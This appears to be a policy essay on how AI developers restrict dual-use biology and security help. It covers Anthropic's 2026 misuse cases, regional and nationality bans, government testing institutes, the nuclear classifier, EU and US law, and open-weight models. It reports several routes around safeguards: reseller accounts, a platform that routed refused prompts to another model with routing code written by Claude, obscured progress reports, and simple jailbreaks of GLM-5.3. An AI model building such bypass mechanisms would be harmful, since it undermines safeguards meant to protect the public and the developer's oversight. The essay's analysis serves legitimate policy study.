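Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of it involved hacking, surveillance, fraud and conventional weapons, but five cases involved biology. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published evidence of this kind before. In all five cases, the users got around the regional block and Anthropic banned their accounts. None of the five involved Fable or Mythos.

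In May 2026 Anthropic's safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for weeks or months. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, and Anthropic feared that the work could make the virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Although the classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, Anthropic investigated and traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in unsupported regions. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts because the platform evaded both the regional block and the safety filters.

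In the avian influenza case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how the virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic was concerned that the results might help someone create a pandemic strain, or that an accident might release one. Its classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among the weakest. Anthropic judged that these models had provided mostly clerical help. It banned the researcher for using Claude from an unsupported region under a concealed identity.

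A user at a state-associated laboratory asked for a grant application about how orthopoxviruses, which include the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox, escape the immune system. Someone could use that knowledge to weaken a virus or to strengthen one. The stated aim was to weaken it, the classifier did not intervene, and Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour. The account belonged to a reseller, a business that sells access to Claude without Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic banned it for that covert access. More than a dozen unrelated customers shared the account, so the ban cut them all off, whatever they were using it for.

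Of the other two researchers, one worked on venom peptides and the other on toxins. The venom researcher wanted to develop painkillers and other medicines, but Anthropic was concerned that the same collection of molecules could yield paralysing agents. The toxin researcher also described mostly medical aims. The toxin work was part of a national research programme, and the researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of some toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. The classifier let most of both projects through because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned both researchers in May for breaking the Supported Regions Policy.

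The developer of the chikungunya platform knew that the scientists disliked refusals and built a mechanism that sent another company's more permissive model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic's own fallback, by contrast, is a weaker model. Claude wrote much of the code for a later version of the platform's mechanism, after the developer presented the task as a way to reduce over-refusal.

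This limits what a refusal by one company can achieve. The classifier worked as intended, but the scientists could still get an answer. The platform's operator also returned within days of the ban. Claude later helped edit papers or other outputs from the same chikungunya research, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains.

### What Anthropic could not establish

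Anthropic calls the people in these cases working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them might expose them to harm, and it also withheld most of the biological detail. Withholding this information is considerate, but it prevents outside specialists from checking the company's judgement and the scientists from publicly answering it. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic also shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities, so those involved may face consequences beyond losing an account.

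Several of the warning signs have innocent explanations. Armies, including the US Army, run laboratories for defensive research. Scientists keep progress reports vague to protect a patent or an unpublished result as well as to hide a weapon. The influenza project also resembles research by Fouchier in Rotterdam and Kawaoka in Wisconsin, which NIH funded and leading journals published. A judgment that such work is too dangerous to assist would apply to their laboratories too. If the work is acceptable there under good supervision, the objection is to the institution or government behind the project, which a refusal based on the subject alone does not address.

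The venom and toxin cases show that a regional rule, unlike a hazard rule, lets Anthropic close accounts without proving, or even alleging, anything about weapons. The classifier had let most of the work pass, and Anthropic didn't cite a breach of its biology rules as the reason for either ban. A scientist doing identical work at a university in a supported country would probably still have an account. A regional rule is convenient when intent is unknowable, but bans made under it aren't evidence that the banned researchers were more dangerous than those who kept their accounts.

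Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate research efforts. Some had notable dual-use potential, but most were ordinary civilian science, even though Anthropic already distrusted the institutions involved. The count of 35 is probably the most useful number in the biology section, because the five cases were selected as the most worrying, while the 35 are closer to a full count. Anthropic took the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers seek out its models, and "not of the imminence of biological threats" (quoted in Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*).

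### Weapons programmes and unwitting scientists

Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, read Anthropic's findings before publication. He told Dustin Volz, for the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. He considers it "imperative that we deny their researchers access" to such capable models, and would limit them to trusted researchers everywhere. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also reviewed the findings. She warned that AI could let people with bad aims "hide in plain sight" behind legitimate research, but did not call for excluding countries in Volz's article.

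Weber's argument applies even when the individual scientist is honest. The Soviet Union employed thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, a biological weapons programme presented as civilian. According to Anthropic, most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the programme who defected in 1992, described colleagues who learned its real purpose only after a promotion. A conscientious virologist could pass any interview about her intentions and still be contributing to a weapon, so a developer that vets only the person would give her access.

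This is a serious argument, but it would justify too much. If honest scientists can serve a weapons programme without knowing it, nothing a scientist in a suspected country says or does can clear her, even if she is sincere and her work looks harmless. One secret programme could then justify excluding every biologist in a country indefinitely. The Biopreparat example is also a reason to look for evidence about institutions, since Biopreparat was an organisation with particular sites and staff, even if outsiders had trouble identifying them.

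Weber also went further than Anthropic by describing the cases as examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant the chikungunya research for a weapon. Klein's narrower point, that gain-of-function research at a military institution is concerning, is much easier to defend. It concerns what the researchers planned and where they would do it, so it could apply to citizens of any country.

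### Passports and location

Anthropic's written policy refers to a user's location and who controls the user's organisation. It does not mention nationality, unlike the US government's June order against Fable. In practice, nationality may still matter. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had blocked people who proved their identity with Russian documents. According to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), they included a paying subscriber in New Zealand, a country Anthropic serves. Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the cause.

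Reports from Chinese users were more mixed. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*, some described losing their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, one of them after an initial approval, while others had kept using Claude. A simple ban on Chinese citizens would not easily explain both outcomes. Anthropic may check someone's identity because it has already detected a connection from an unsupported area or unauthorised resale, and either could be the reason for a ban. But it had published no totals by 12 November, and banned users can appeal only to the company itself, so a Russian scientist in Auckland has no good way to find out the reason for a ban.

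The objection to nationality as a test is that scientists can't change it and it has little to do with their research. A Russian virologist may have left her country because she would not work for its government. Location is a slightly better test, since a government has more power over people inside its borders, but it still treats a military institute and a children's hospital in the same country alike. Both tests also favour the dishonest, because a state programme can acquire an identity or an intermediary abroad, while a careful doctoral student who reads the terms will stay away.

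Suppose a blocked country has 1,000 biologists, 10 of whom work for a weapons programme. Nine of those 10 get past the block, but only a tenth of the other 990 do. The block then stops one weapons researcher and 891 other biologists. These numbers are invented, and better enforcement would improve them. If the block stopped all 10 weapons researchers, many people would think the loss to the other biologists worth it. But the platform operator's return within days suggests that well-organised users are the hardest to keep out.

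The argument for a regional block is that it still slows such people down, raises their costs and gives the developer clear grounds to close any of their accounts it discovers. But it may also make them harder to watch, because a scientist who would otherwise have used an account under her own name and employer may instead reach Claude through a reseller and appear only as a random email address.

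### Evidence for excluding a whole country

Under an institution-level rule, a developer would refuse laboratories that give specific cause for concern and let others in the same country apply. Anthropic must already have some ability to do this, because it linked about 35 research efforts to particular state institutions. In the example above, suppose the suspect institutes employed seven of the ten weapons researchers and 100 colleagues. Blocking only those institutes would burden far fewer people than a national ban, but it would miss the three researchers who worked under civilian cover. A country-wide rule is therefore better only if such cover is common and the developer can keep those researchers out.

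Evidence that civilian laboratories commonly serve as cover for weapons work would have to come from inspections, defectors or intelligence about how a country runs its laboratories today. Anthropic's five anonymous cases can't provide that evidence, and the history of Biopreparat shows only that such cover is possible. Governments hold most of the relevant evidence and often keep it secret. A developer could at least state which kind of evidence it relies on to exclude each country, and review the exclusion when that evidence changes.

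Anthropic's argument about legal compulsion applies more naturally to a whole country, since a law that forces people to cooperate with the security services covers the hospital as well as the army. But many governments can compel their companies and citizens, including some that Anthropic serves. To justify excluding a country, Anthropic would need reason to think that country's government uses such powers to obtain biological research for weapons. It would also have to explain why refusing the hospital's routine questions would deny the government anything useful. This is easy to explain for a model that could design a new pathogen, but not for help with hospital statistics.

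The difficulty of checking institutions could justify some exclusions for a time. In North Korea, a foreign company has almost no way to verify what a laboratory does, and few scientists there could apply independently. Many biologists at China's universities and hospitals publish internationally and work with foreign colleagues who could vouch for them. Treating the two countries alike ignores most of what a developer could find out. The April exclusion of DR Congo and Sudan had no published security case.

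Anthropic concluded from the five cases that safe access to advanced biology will require "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy", which is an argument for judging laboratories individually. Its verification programme for biologists is meant to do this, but only in supported countries. A vaccine researcher at a civilian hospital in Wuhan cannot apply, even if she has twenty years of published work and a foreign co-author willing to vouch for her.

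## Safety institutes, government partners and laws behind the developers' judgments

Governments play a part in some of developers' judgments about hazards. Government testers examine some models before release, a US nuclear agency helped Anthropic build one of its filters, and laws in Europe and the United States require developers to manage the most serious risks. A virologist whose question Claude Fable 5 blocks might therefore assume that the block has some public authority behind it.

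Whether a public body's involvement gives a company's rule public authority depends on what the body contributed. It may advise the company, offering expertise but leaving the decision to the company. It may verify the company's claims by checking them against evidence. It may delegate, handing the company part of its own power to make a rule, within limits and with the ability to take that power back. Or it may command, giving an order that the company must obey. Only delegation can give public authority to a rule that the company writes for itself. A command also has the state's authority, but it covers only what the state ordered.

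### What the institutes test

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023 to test what advanced models can do and how well their safeguards hold. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute's staff have found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But developers share their models voluntarily, and the institute has no legal power to require it.

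*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, examined this arrangement. The committee wrote that the institute "is not a regulator". The committee also listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or halt its deployment. A company can release a model even if the institute thinks it is dangerous. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* recorded an earlier government promise to put the institute on a statutory footing, but in November 2026 Britain still had no legislation on the safety of frontier AI.

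The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because the safeguards would hide what the model itself can do. Officials can also test in classified settings. The agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", and when the Commerce Department wanted to restrict Fable in June, it used export-control law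 instead.

Trump's June executive order created a separate government scheme for testing models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency both sets a classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Participating developers then give the government access before trusted partners receive the model. The federation recommends that independent research centres already working for the Defense Department assess the standard, and that the government publish its criteria for choosing partners. Officials finalised the tests in August but did not immediately explain the metrics or how they would report results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for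 testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Some secrecy is reasonable for a test of hacking skill, but a security researcher who loses a model's help with her work can't find out whether the government's test contributed.

### Better evidence and the right to decide

An institute's check can make a developer's judgment more reliable without authorising the developer to act on it. If a developer wrongly judges a dangerous model to be safe one time in ten, and an institute catches half of these mistakes, the error rate falls to one in twenty. This could be very valuable, since a single mistake might be catastrophic. But the institute has only established what the model can do. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and how much legitimate research to block to reduce it. The Commons committee thought such decisions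 "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

Testers also mostly look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, rather than for legitimate requests that are wrongly blocked, so a bad result gives the developer a reason to tighten its filter. A filter that blocked all school biology would do very well on such a test. To judge whether a rule on virology is proportionate, an institute would also need evidence of how much the filter hinders legitimate researchers.

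Outsiders do not always check a developer's evidence about danger. Anthropic gave outside testers an early version of Mythos 5.1 to assess some risks, but disclosed no outside assessment of its finding that the model fell short of its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. That finding depended heavily on a few experts. It may well be right, but the public has to take much of it on trust. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, says in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is also no agreed way to judge whether a developer's biological safeguards are good enough. It wants developers to report on each version of a model they offer, because the public version and the one for vetted laboratories may have different safeguards.

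### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic went beyond testing and built a filter for nuclear weapons questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. A private company has trouble assessing this risk alone because the most important information is secret.

The agency's staff first spent a year trying, in a secure environment, to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons rather than energy, medicine or policy, written so that the company's staff could see it without learning anything too highly classified. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Because the two sides could not freely share nuclear secrets or users' private conversations, they tested the classifier on invented prompts. The agency checked whether the classifier had labelled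 them correctly, and Anthropic refined it.

In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts must therefore have been about weapons (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73), whereas in real traffic almost none are. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 prompts, so perhaps 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 30 would still have about a 7 per cent chance of flagging none of the 80. The test therefore supports a low rate of false alarms but can't show that the rate is zero. When Anthropic tried the classifier on real conversations, it flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together,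 classified them as harmless.

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in nuclear safety, considers the project security theatre. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Her objection is strong if the danger is that Claude will reveal secrets, but weaker if a model can help someone combine public facts and correct their mistakes, which is the kind of uplift developers worry about in biology. The agency's staff presumably learned which description is more accurate, but the findings that would settle the question are not public.

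In this case a public agency helped define the hazard and checked the labels, so the resulting rule has a better claim to public backing than any rule Anthropic wrote on its own. But the agency only advised and verified. It did not require Anthropic to use the classifier, and Anthropic decides what happens to a flagged conversation. The company offered its approach to the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, who may adopt it "if they choose".

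The method would also be harder to repeat in biology. Governments have kept nuclear weapons design secret since the 1940s, and one agency in each nuclear state knows roughly which information is secret. But most of what a virologist needs is published in journals, and no government office has an authoritative list of which parts are too dangerous to explain.

### Government partners in access programmes

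Anthropic is setting up its access programme for life scientists "in partnership with the US government", but does not say in its announcement what the government does. If officials only suggest what to look for in an applicant, the company still decides who gets access. If they can veto applicants, the government is exercising power through the company's application process, and a rejected scientist would need to know this to complain to the right place. A foreign state would then also have a say in whether a virologist in São Paulo could use the tool.

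Public bodies take part in OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense mainly as users. OpenAI sponsors access to its biology model for developers of defensive tools. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of its government partners, is examining how the model can help find medical countermeasures. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, also has access, and the company Fourth Eon Biosecurity is testing the model for screening DNA orders. These partners can tell OpenAI when its safeguards obstruct useful work, and OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes such partnerships as a source of evidence for safeguards and governance. But a government laboratory that accepts access to a model does not thereby endorse the rules for everyone who lacks it.

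The partnerships may reduce the pressure to fix those rules. Government biologists have influence that ordinary virologists lack, but they have less reason to object to the restrictions once they can use the unrestricted model.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including biological ones. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can do this. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, and companies that sign can rely on the chapter to show that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission (2025). ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as having signed the Code by August 2025, while xAI had signed only the safety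 chapter and Meta had declined. Meta must still comply with the Act and show the Commission by other means that it does.

The chapter names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and offensive hacking, among those that every signatory must assess. However, each company writes its own criteria for when a risk is acceptable. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that the rules leave developers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and report biological risk. It identified three resulting problems for the EU's AI Office, which supervises them:

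- Companies use different methods and points of comparison, so officials can't easily compare their results.
- Evaluations concentrate on the ordinary public version of a model and pay less attention to versions for vetted users.
- Officials have little view of how a company responds when new evidence of danger emerges, before or after release.

GovAI recommends that companies commit in advance to a specific response for each level of model ability. If Anthropic had made such a commitment, officials could have asked why it imposed the broad biology block on Fable even though it had judged the model below the threshold for new weapons. GovAI also wants companies to report, in a standard format, how well their safeguards work and how much uplift their models give.

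The AI Office has begun to develop its own expertise. In February 2026 it chose a consortium that includes SecureBio (2026) and GovAI to build tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. GovAI therefore has some stake in the EU doing more evaluation, though its criticisms are specific enough for others to check. The law also has a gap around specialised biological models, where the danger may be greatest. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* argues that the AI Office's technical definitions conflict with the Act's concern about these models, some of which could make an attack far more devastating.

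California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It covers cyberattacks mainly when the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so it may not cover a person who uses a model to write an exploit. It excludes information publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. It therefore does not require developers to block the virologist's question about how influenza enters a cell. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives 15 days.

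Both state laws can make a developer keep its promises, but they let the developer decide most of what those promises contain. A company could comply with a published framework that blocks all virology questions or one that allows answers to most of them.

The EU Act comes closest to delegation. Legislators imposed the duty, let companies choose much of the method, and gave the Commission power to make a company restrict or withdraw a model. Defenders of the developers can point out that safety regulators often set a goal and leave the means to the firm that understands the machinery. That is a good argument that Anthropic has a public mandate in Europe to have some hazard rule for biology. It is a much weaker argument for the particular rule, because a duty to reduce biological risk does not settle whether a filter should block toxicology. To settle that, the AI Office would need to see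 how the filter works and weigh the research it blocks against the attacks it prevents. GovAI's findings suggest that the office is some way from being able to see how the filter works.

Politicians have also begun to ask for the power to give AI developers orders. In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state set baseline standards for AI companies, require independent testing throughout development and have the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The federal government had already been acting with less formal authority. In July Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If standards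 were written beforehand, companies and users would at least know what to expect, which they did not with the June order against Fable.

### Authority beyond the border

A US or British body is accountable to its own public, but the developers' hazard rules bind people in nearly every country. Even Britain found in September that its testing of new models depended on American consent. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until US officials had tested them, and Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). An official explained that "they're American companies". The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). By 12 October the institute was evaluating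 the latest models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

The British government has since sought firmer powers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a proposed clause that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The clause would make the British check harder for the US government to end. It would also give British voters more say over an American company's rules, but a Brazilian virologist would gain only whatever protection British officials secured for her.

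About ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar institutes, often with British help. When their international network first met in November 2024, Kenya was its only African member, and it had no members from Latin America. The network lets institutes share methods, which should make their findings more reliable and help smaller countries that could not test a frontier model alone. It has no power to approve a developer's rule, but governments could agree to use one another's results, as aviation authorities do with safety certificates. Brazil's regulator, for example, could then rely on a British test and decide for itself what Brazilian scientists may ask.

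In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue open to every member state, including those without an institute. The panel's reports are advisory, and the dialogue cannot require a company to loosen or tighten a filter. The Commons committee has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain can help secure during the country's G20 presidency in 2027. States that joined such a treaty could use it to delegate real authority.

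Most of the world's states, including the United States and Brazil, have joined the Biological Weapons Convention and promised not to help anyone make biological weapons. This gives a developer's ban on weapons help much wider backing than any national law could. But these states also promised the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes. The treaty binds governments, and they have never agreed on how an AI company should treat a question that is useful for both weapons and peaceful work.

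## Researchers who turn to open-weight models

After a resurgence of Lassa fever, a viral disease spread mostly by rats, Nigeria's federal government called on researchers to develop vaccines. One Nigerian scientist, whose laboratory builds vaccines from phages (viruses that infect only bacteria), responded. The scientist planned to compare the Lassa strains circulating in the country, choose fragments that a person's immune system would recognise, and attach them to the phages.

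The scientist asked three AI systems for help. ChatGPT and Claude reportedly treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited what they would provide. DeepSeek, a Chinese system, gave substantially more help, including with designing the fragments. This is one person's experience, and the scientist had not yet tested the fragments in the laboratory, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's help was any good.

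The scientist supports safeguards in biology but came away from the episode with some awkward questions. If one model declines and another answers, does the safeguard lower the risk or only send people to a company with a different threshold? Could a model identify users who mean well? And how could people in every country agree on rules for their own safety, when the burden may fall hardest on those who study diseases endemic to poorer countries?

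DeepSeek releases open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A researcher who dislikes Anthropic's or OpenAI's hazard rules can therefore switch to one of these models, but so can an attacker. How much this matters depends on how capable the open-weight models are.

### How far behind they are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by counting back to the first public closed model that had matched Kimi's score on a general index of ability. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

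These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which may be one reason for the difference.

The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to be somewhat wider in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry reached a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

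A few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. But open-weight models are improving quickly. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

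UK AISI warns against applying its figures to other subjects. For biology and chemistry, the evidence is mostly test scores, which are hard to convert into months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model correctly answered 91.4 per cent of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 90.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5 per cent for GPT-5.5. On another set of science problems, it scored 74.5 per cent and the two closed models scored about 79 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

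Exam scores are weak evidence of whether a model can fix a failing experiment. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a more relevant test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. In August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on that test. Both open-weight and closed models have improved since, so that figure is a poor guide to the present gap.

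In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, the biologists Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked several models to research a method that breaks open human cells in a patient's sample to make a pathogen's genetic material easier to find. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Quick, an expert on the method, graded the other answers. Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model each scored 85 per cent at their highest effort setting, and Opus 5 scored 75 per cent at its "high" setting. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents, and Opus 5's cost $2.15.

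When the open-weight models also ran at "high", none of them beat Opus 5, and DeepSeek's score fell to 60 per cent, so the result is less favourable to them than it looks. One question with one grader isn't enough to rank models, but the test does show that a biologist who was refused an answer could get a competent one elsewhere for very little money.

### The safeguards they ship with

Open-weight models generally refuse less than the strictest closed ones. Marshall and colleagues tested models on the hazardous questions in BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test. The open-weight model that refused the most, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1 per cent. GLM-5.2 refused 33.4 per cent, and more than half of the open-weight models refused less than 30 per cent. Some closed models refuse only slightly more than gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.5, for example, refused 52.3 per cent when the group retested it in July.

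CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 had safeguards that stopped it from trying to write cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Anthropic, which published the paper, competes with Z.ai, but the government tests of the earlier models also found weak safeguards.

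A person who runs a copy of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The developer can't watch what that person does, close an account or recall the copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists tamper-resistant safeguards among the field's unsolved problems.

### Does the freedom to leave replace a mandate?

A restaurant needs no mandate for its dress code, because a customer who dislikes it can eat somewhere else. If a virologist can take her question to DeepSeek, Anthropic's filter begins to look like a dress code too, and her complaint is only that she prefers Anthropic's cooking. (A company with enough market power might owe its customers more than a restaurant does.)

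Philosophers have had a similar argument about governments. John Locke thought that people who live in a country tacitly consent to its rule. David Hume replied that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave. Hume's objection also applies to researchers, because an alternative is no use to someone who can't afford or operate it.

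Researchers can usually afford to use an open-weight model if another company runs it. UK AISI estimated that, at list prices, one long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But a researcher who relies on a hosting company again depends on someone else's rules. The host can add a filter, keep records or refuse to serve users in her country.

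Running the model herself would free her from that, but the best open-weight models are enormous. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Park 2026, *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*). Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, the capacity of about ten Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. Few university departments have that many. A smaller model may be enough, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A laboratory with one good computer can therefore switch to an open-weight model, but the model may be a year behind the frontier.

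Language could be a further barrier. Constantinides and Quick wrote their question in English, and BioTIER did not cover prompts in several languages. A Brazilian student who works in Portuguese would have to find out for herself whether the open-weight models perform as well in that language.

A researcher can therefore switch to an open-weight model for some work, such as summarising papers or, it seems, helping to choose vaccine fragments. Her copy will also behave the same way next year, whatever a company does to its filters, and no closed developer offers that. But switching won't help if her project needs abilities that only the newest closed models have.

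Leaving a restrictive provider also resolves only the customer's complaint. The people an engineered epidemic would infect can't protect themselves by switching to a provider with stricter rules, and they never agreed to let Z.ai or Moonshot release a model that blocks so little.

A closed developer that relies on this defence is also in an odd position when it criticises open-weight models for lax safeguards. If every open-weight model adopted lasting safeguards as strict as Anthropic's, the refused virologist would have no alternative, and Anthropic could no longer argue that she can go elsewhere.

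### The most permissive provider decides

Suppose several people can each take an action alone that would affect everybody. All of them mean well, but each must estimate whether the action would do more good than harm, and some estimates will be wrong. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the action happens as soon as the most optimistic person thinks it worthwhile, even if the rest correctly think it harmful. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the object's value.

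For AI, the action is answering a hazardous question. If five providers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one answers is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). With ten providers, it is 65 per cent. To keep it below 10 per cent with ten providers, each would have to refuse about 99 per cent of the time.

Real providers are not independent, and the presence of one very permissive provider matters more than the number of providers, however careful the others are. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered nearly all of BioTIER's hazardous questions, and Marshall and colleagues found that asking six models instead of one added only nine more answers. Four leading closed models together answered about 60 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered none that the other three had not.

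Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the others' judgement, for example by discussing the decision or holding a vote. A developer about to release a model could ask why its competitors have held back, but in practice developers tend to ask what their competitors have already released. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that people should judge an open-weight release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it changes the danger compared with existing alternatives. OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology and hacking. They found that it might marginally increase the biological capabilities already available from open-weight models, and this result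 contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, because withholding what everyone already has protects nobody. It is less reassuring over many releases, because small increases compound. If each of ten releases is 3 per cent more capable than the last, no single step looks important, but together they add 34 per cent. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, and nobody can take it back, so the most permissive developer influences what other developers consider acceptable as well as what users can get.

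SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* objects that companies make these decisions largely on their own, and proposes a US national standard for access to advanced biological abilities. Such a standard would help with American models but do much less about a model that a company in Beijing has already put online.

### Experts, beginners and borrowed time

A determined expert loses little when a closed model refuses. She knows which other models exist, can check their answers and may be able to run one herself. At least one reseller platform has also rerouted refused prompts automatically. The rules are more likely to stop a beginner who gives up after the first refusal, but even this protection is weak because switching models takes no technical skill, as Marshall and colleagues point out.

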